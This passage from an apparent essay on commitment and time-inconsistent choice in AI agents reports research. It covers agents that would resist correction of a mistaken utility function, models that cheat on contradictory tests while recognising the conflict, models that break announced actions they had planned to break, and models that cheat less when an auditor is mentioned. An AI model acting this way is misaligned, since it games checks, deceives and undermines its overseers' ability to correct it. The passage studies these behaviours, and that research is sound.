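The agent would prefer to continue and wait, but it foresees that it would take the 3 early, so it stops at once and gets 8. If it could remove the option of taking the 3 early, it would get 9. It is a sophisticated Strotz agent, and it would give up as much as 1 to commit itself to waiting.

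Foresight doesn't always determine how such an agent ranks menus. The two-step agent could make either of two forecasts about itself, and each would be correct if the agent acted on it. If it expects to stop only at odd-numbered steps, it stops now for 1/2, because the next step at which it expects to stop is too far ahead for it to care about. It would then give up as much as 1/6 to be sure of stopping at the second step. If it expects to stop only at even-numbered steps, it goes on, gets 2/3, and gains nothing from commitment. Lattimore and Hutter count this ambiguity as a further reason to give agents consistent weights.

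They also note that many game-playing programs search a fixed number of moves ahead, which is the same kind of discounting. They add that serious inconsistency seems rare in practice, since few games reward endless delay. Small inconsistencies, such as rounding errors in the weights, can cause only small losses.

An artificial agent may also have a remedy that people lack. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) treats an AI assistant as able to commit credibly to a plan if nobody can switch it off. Like the resolute dieter, such an agent could fix its later actions in advance without giving anything up.

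### Agents whose objective may change

A program that can edit its own code might change its own goals. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, give the example of a chess program that finds a command that would replace its utility function with one that is always at its maximum. They compare three ways the program might evaluate the future.

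| Agent | Whose utility function it uses | Does it foresee how the change would affect its play? | What it does with the command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have | Makes no difference | Uses it |
| Ignorant | Its present one | No | Is indifferent |
| Realistic | Its present one | Yes | Declines it |

Only the realistic agent judges the future by a stable criterion and foresees what it will do. Everitt and colleagues prove that any change this agent makes to itself is harmless by its original utility function. Since the agent can also decline the command without effort, it has no reason to want the command removed. The benchmark result therefore holds, and the agent isn't tempted.

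The proof covers only changes that the agent makes itself. If someone else is going to change its objective, the agent faces Strotz's problem. Suppose the chess program values a win at 1 and a draw at 0.4, and its designers will soon make it prefer draws. A position that leaves both results open is now worth only 0.4 to the program, because it will choose the draw after the change, while a position that allows only a win is worth 1. The new objective corresponds to v, and the program would prefer to commit itself before the change.

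The designers may not want the agent to have this wish for commitment. Everitt and colleagues point out that if the original utility function was a mistake, a realistic agent will resist attempts to correct it. An agent whose utility function changes as it learns will likewise want to stop learning. An agent that kept one utility function and learned only what satisfies that function would want to keep its options open, like the diner who waits to see the weather.

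### What would count as evidence for language models?

Before giving a language model a task, researchers could let it choose between a restricted and an unrestricted set of actions. The choice would have to affect which set it gets, and the model would have to rank the sets the same way when their wording or order changed. Chance should sometimes override the choice, as in Toussaert's experiment with the story. If a model chose the restriction, didn't get it, and then did what it had wanted to rule out, it would resemble a Strotz agent. To find a self-control cost, researchers would need a model that gives something up to have an option removed, even though it reliably refuses that option when it is available.

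No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have done this. The closest experiments compare models' statements or judgments with their behavior.

Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, gave five models 20 short programming tasks, each with one test that contradicted the specification, so an honest solution could not pass every test. Each model did each task under six conditions, for 600 attempts in all. Two Claude models never cheated, while GPT-5.6 Sol, Qwen3.7-Plus and DeepSeek V4 Pro cheated in 86, 69 and 65 percent of their attempts. In 95 percent of the cheating attempts, the model's reasoning identified the conflict. In an earlier part of the study, GPT-5.6 Sol had rejected the shortcut in all 200 workplace dilemmas it answered.

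That looks like giving in, but Ozer and Nti speak only of "functional self-control" and claim nothing about inner experience. They note that a model may take a shortcut because it serves the objective it has. One of their follow-up experiments supports this. The original instructions asked for a solution that followed the specification, but also said that the task would be accepted when all tests passed. When Ozer and Nti added that the specification took priority and that reporting a conflict was acceptable, seven models completed 280 attempts without cheating once. The models may therefore have wrongly taken the unclear original instructions to mean that passing the tests came first. The dilemmas were also different from these tasks, so the models' answers to them don't show how they would have ranked the options here.

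Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Principled Under Pressure*, matches judgement and action more closely, using 248 scenarios in which some pressure favours breaking a moral norm. In one, a hospital loses a bonus, and perhaps three jobs, if an employee, Dana, reports the true waiting time of 38 minutes. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct judged that Dana should report it. When told that it was Dana and offered the same options, it reported 29 minutes in 20 of 32 runs. In one in five of the scenarios that passed screening, this model usually took an option it had judged wrong. It did so less often when the pressure was absent.

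Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct showed a similar gap, but the method detected no gap in three other models. One of the three, Tulu 3, starts from the same base weights as the Llama model, so the gap depends on later training. Reasoning about the stakes before acting reduced the gap in both models that had it. This is fairly good evidence that some models' choices depart from their own judgements. But the models never had a chance to remove the tempting option in advance, and they judged what Dana should do rather than ranking menus.

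A departure can also have other causes. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) separates a model's preferences from limited planning, random choice and a tendency to repeat its last action. A model that does not plan far enough ahead may make the same choice as one that gives too much weight to the present.

### Do language models have a stable ranking, and foresight?

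Evidence on time preference suggests that language models' rankings are often unstable. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, found that models discounted delayed money several times less steeply than people do, but inconsistently across contexts. When one small model had to pick an investment that would pay out before a deadline, about half the time it picked one that wouldn't, mostly because of the order in which the options appeared.

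Ozer and Nti asked seven models to choose between smaller sums today and larger sums later. Telling a model that it was under pressure multiplied its estimated discount rate by 2.8 in a new conversation, but by 12.6 when the same sentence followed its first set of answers. They suggest that a model treats a repeated question as a request to answer differently. In any case, a high discount rate is not evidence of temptation, because a consistent agent can be very impatient.

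Rankings may also shift while a model is thinking. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports an average of six switches in the preferred action before a model settled on one. These switches may simply be part of deliberation, so researchers should record a model's ranking of menus only after it has finished reasoning.

It is also doubtful that models can foresee their own behaviour. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked models how often they would, for example, abandon a correct answer when a user objected, and compared these predictions with the models' actual behaviour. Across nine evaluations, the average correlation was only 0.04. It rose to 0.24 when the models saw the exact test questions, but their predictions were just as accurate when the question was about AI agents in general. The models also predicted less harmful behaviour for themselves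 than for a generic agent. A model that ranked menus by such predictions would usually be naive.

Other work is more favourable. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) interprets earlier studies as showing that models predict their own behaviour better than other models can. One of those studies first trained the models to predict their own behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar found that such training can improve a model's predictions of the behaviour it covers, but that it also changes that behaviour, so the predictions partly describe how the model behaved before training.

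### Other reasons for a restriction

Even a stable preference for fewer actions would not be enough, because a language model might have it for reasons unrelated to temptation.

An artificial agent may prefer a restriction because it makes the agent credible to others, like the firm that gives up the power to accommodate a rival. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, had models play repeated games in which they made a private plan, announced an action and then acted. In the conditions with the most deception, the models had already planned to break more than 90 percent of the announcements they broke. An observer who saw only the announcement and the action might think the model had given in at the last moment, when it had in fact followed its plan. Researchers should therefore compare later choices with private rankings, and check whether the model still prefers the restriction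 when nobody else will know about it.

An artificial agent may expect someone to judge its choices. In a follow-up analysis, Ozer and Nti found that a note about a human auditor reduced Kimi K3's cheating from 57 of 60 attempts to 26, though most of the other models that cheated did not respond to the note. A model that is sensitive to auditors might ask for a restriction because doing so looks responsible.

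Imitation of human text is harder to rule out. Models' training text includes a great deal about diets, smoking and New Year's resolutions. In Ozer and Nti's dilemmas, models chose the shortcut in 1 of 700 answers when answering as themselves, and in 64 of 700 when told to assume human impulses. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025) includes a transcript in which a model answered a questionnaire about delayed rewards, then described its answer as simulating a plausible human pattern. That explanation may be no more reliable than the answer itself, but a model's request for commitment could also be an imitation of human text.

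A model might also prefer fewer options because it chooses badly from long lists. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) reports that accuracy falls as the number of options grows, even when models reason step by step. Researchers could test for this by replacing the tempting option with a harmless one. If the model still prefers a shorter list, the length is probably the reason.

Restrictions that developers impose show nothing about the agent's own ranking, however well they work. In *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026), an agent playing a game kept to its plan while a separate component stored its commitments. Without that component, it abandoned the plan in both of the runs where the researchers could measure this. The agent evidently needed help to stick to its plan, but its designers chose the component, and nobody asked the agent whether it wanted one.
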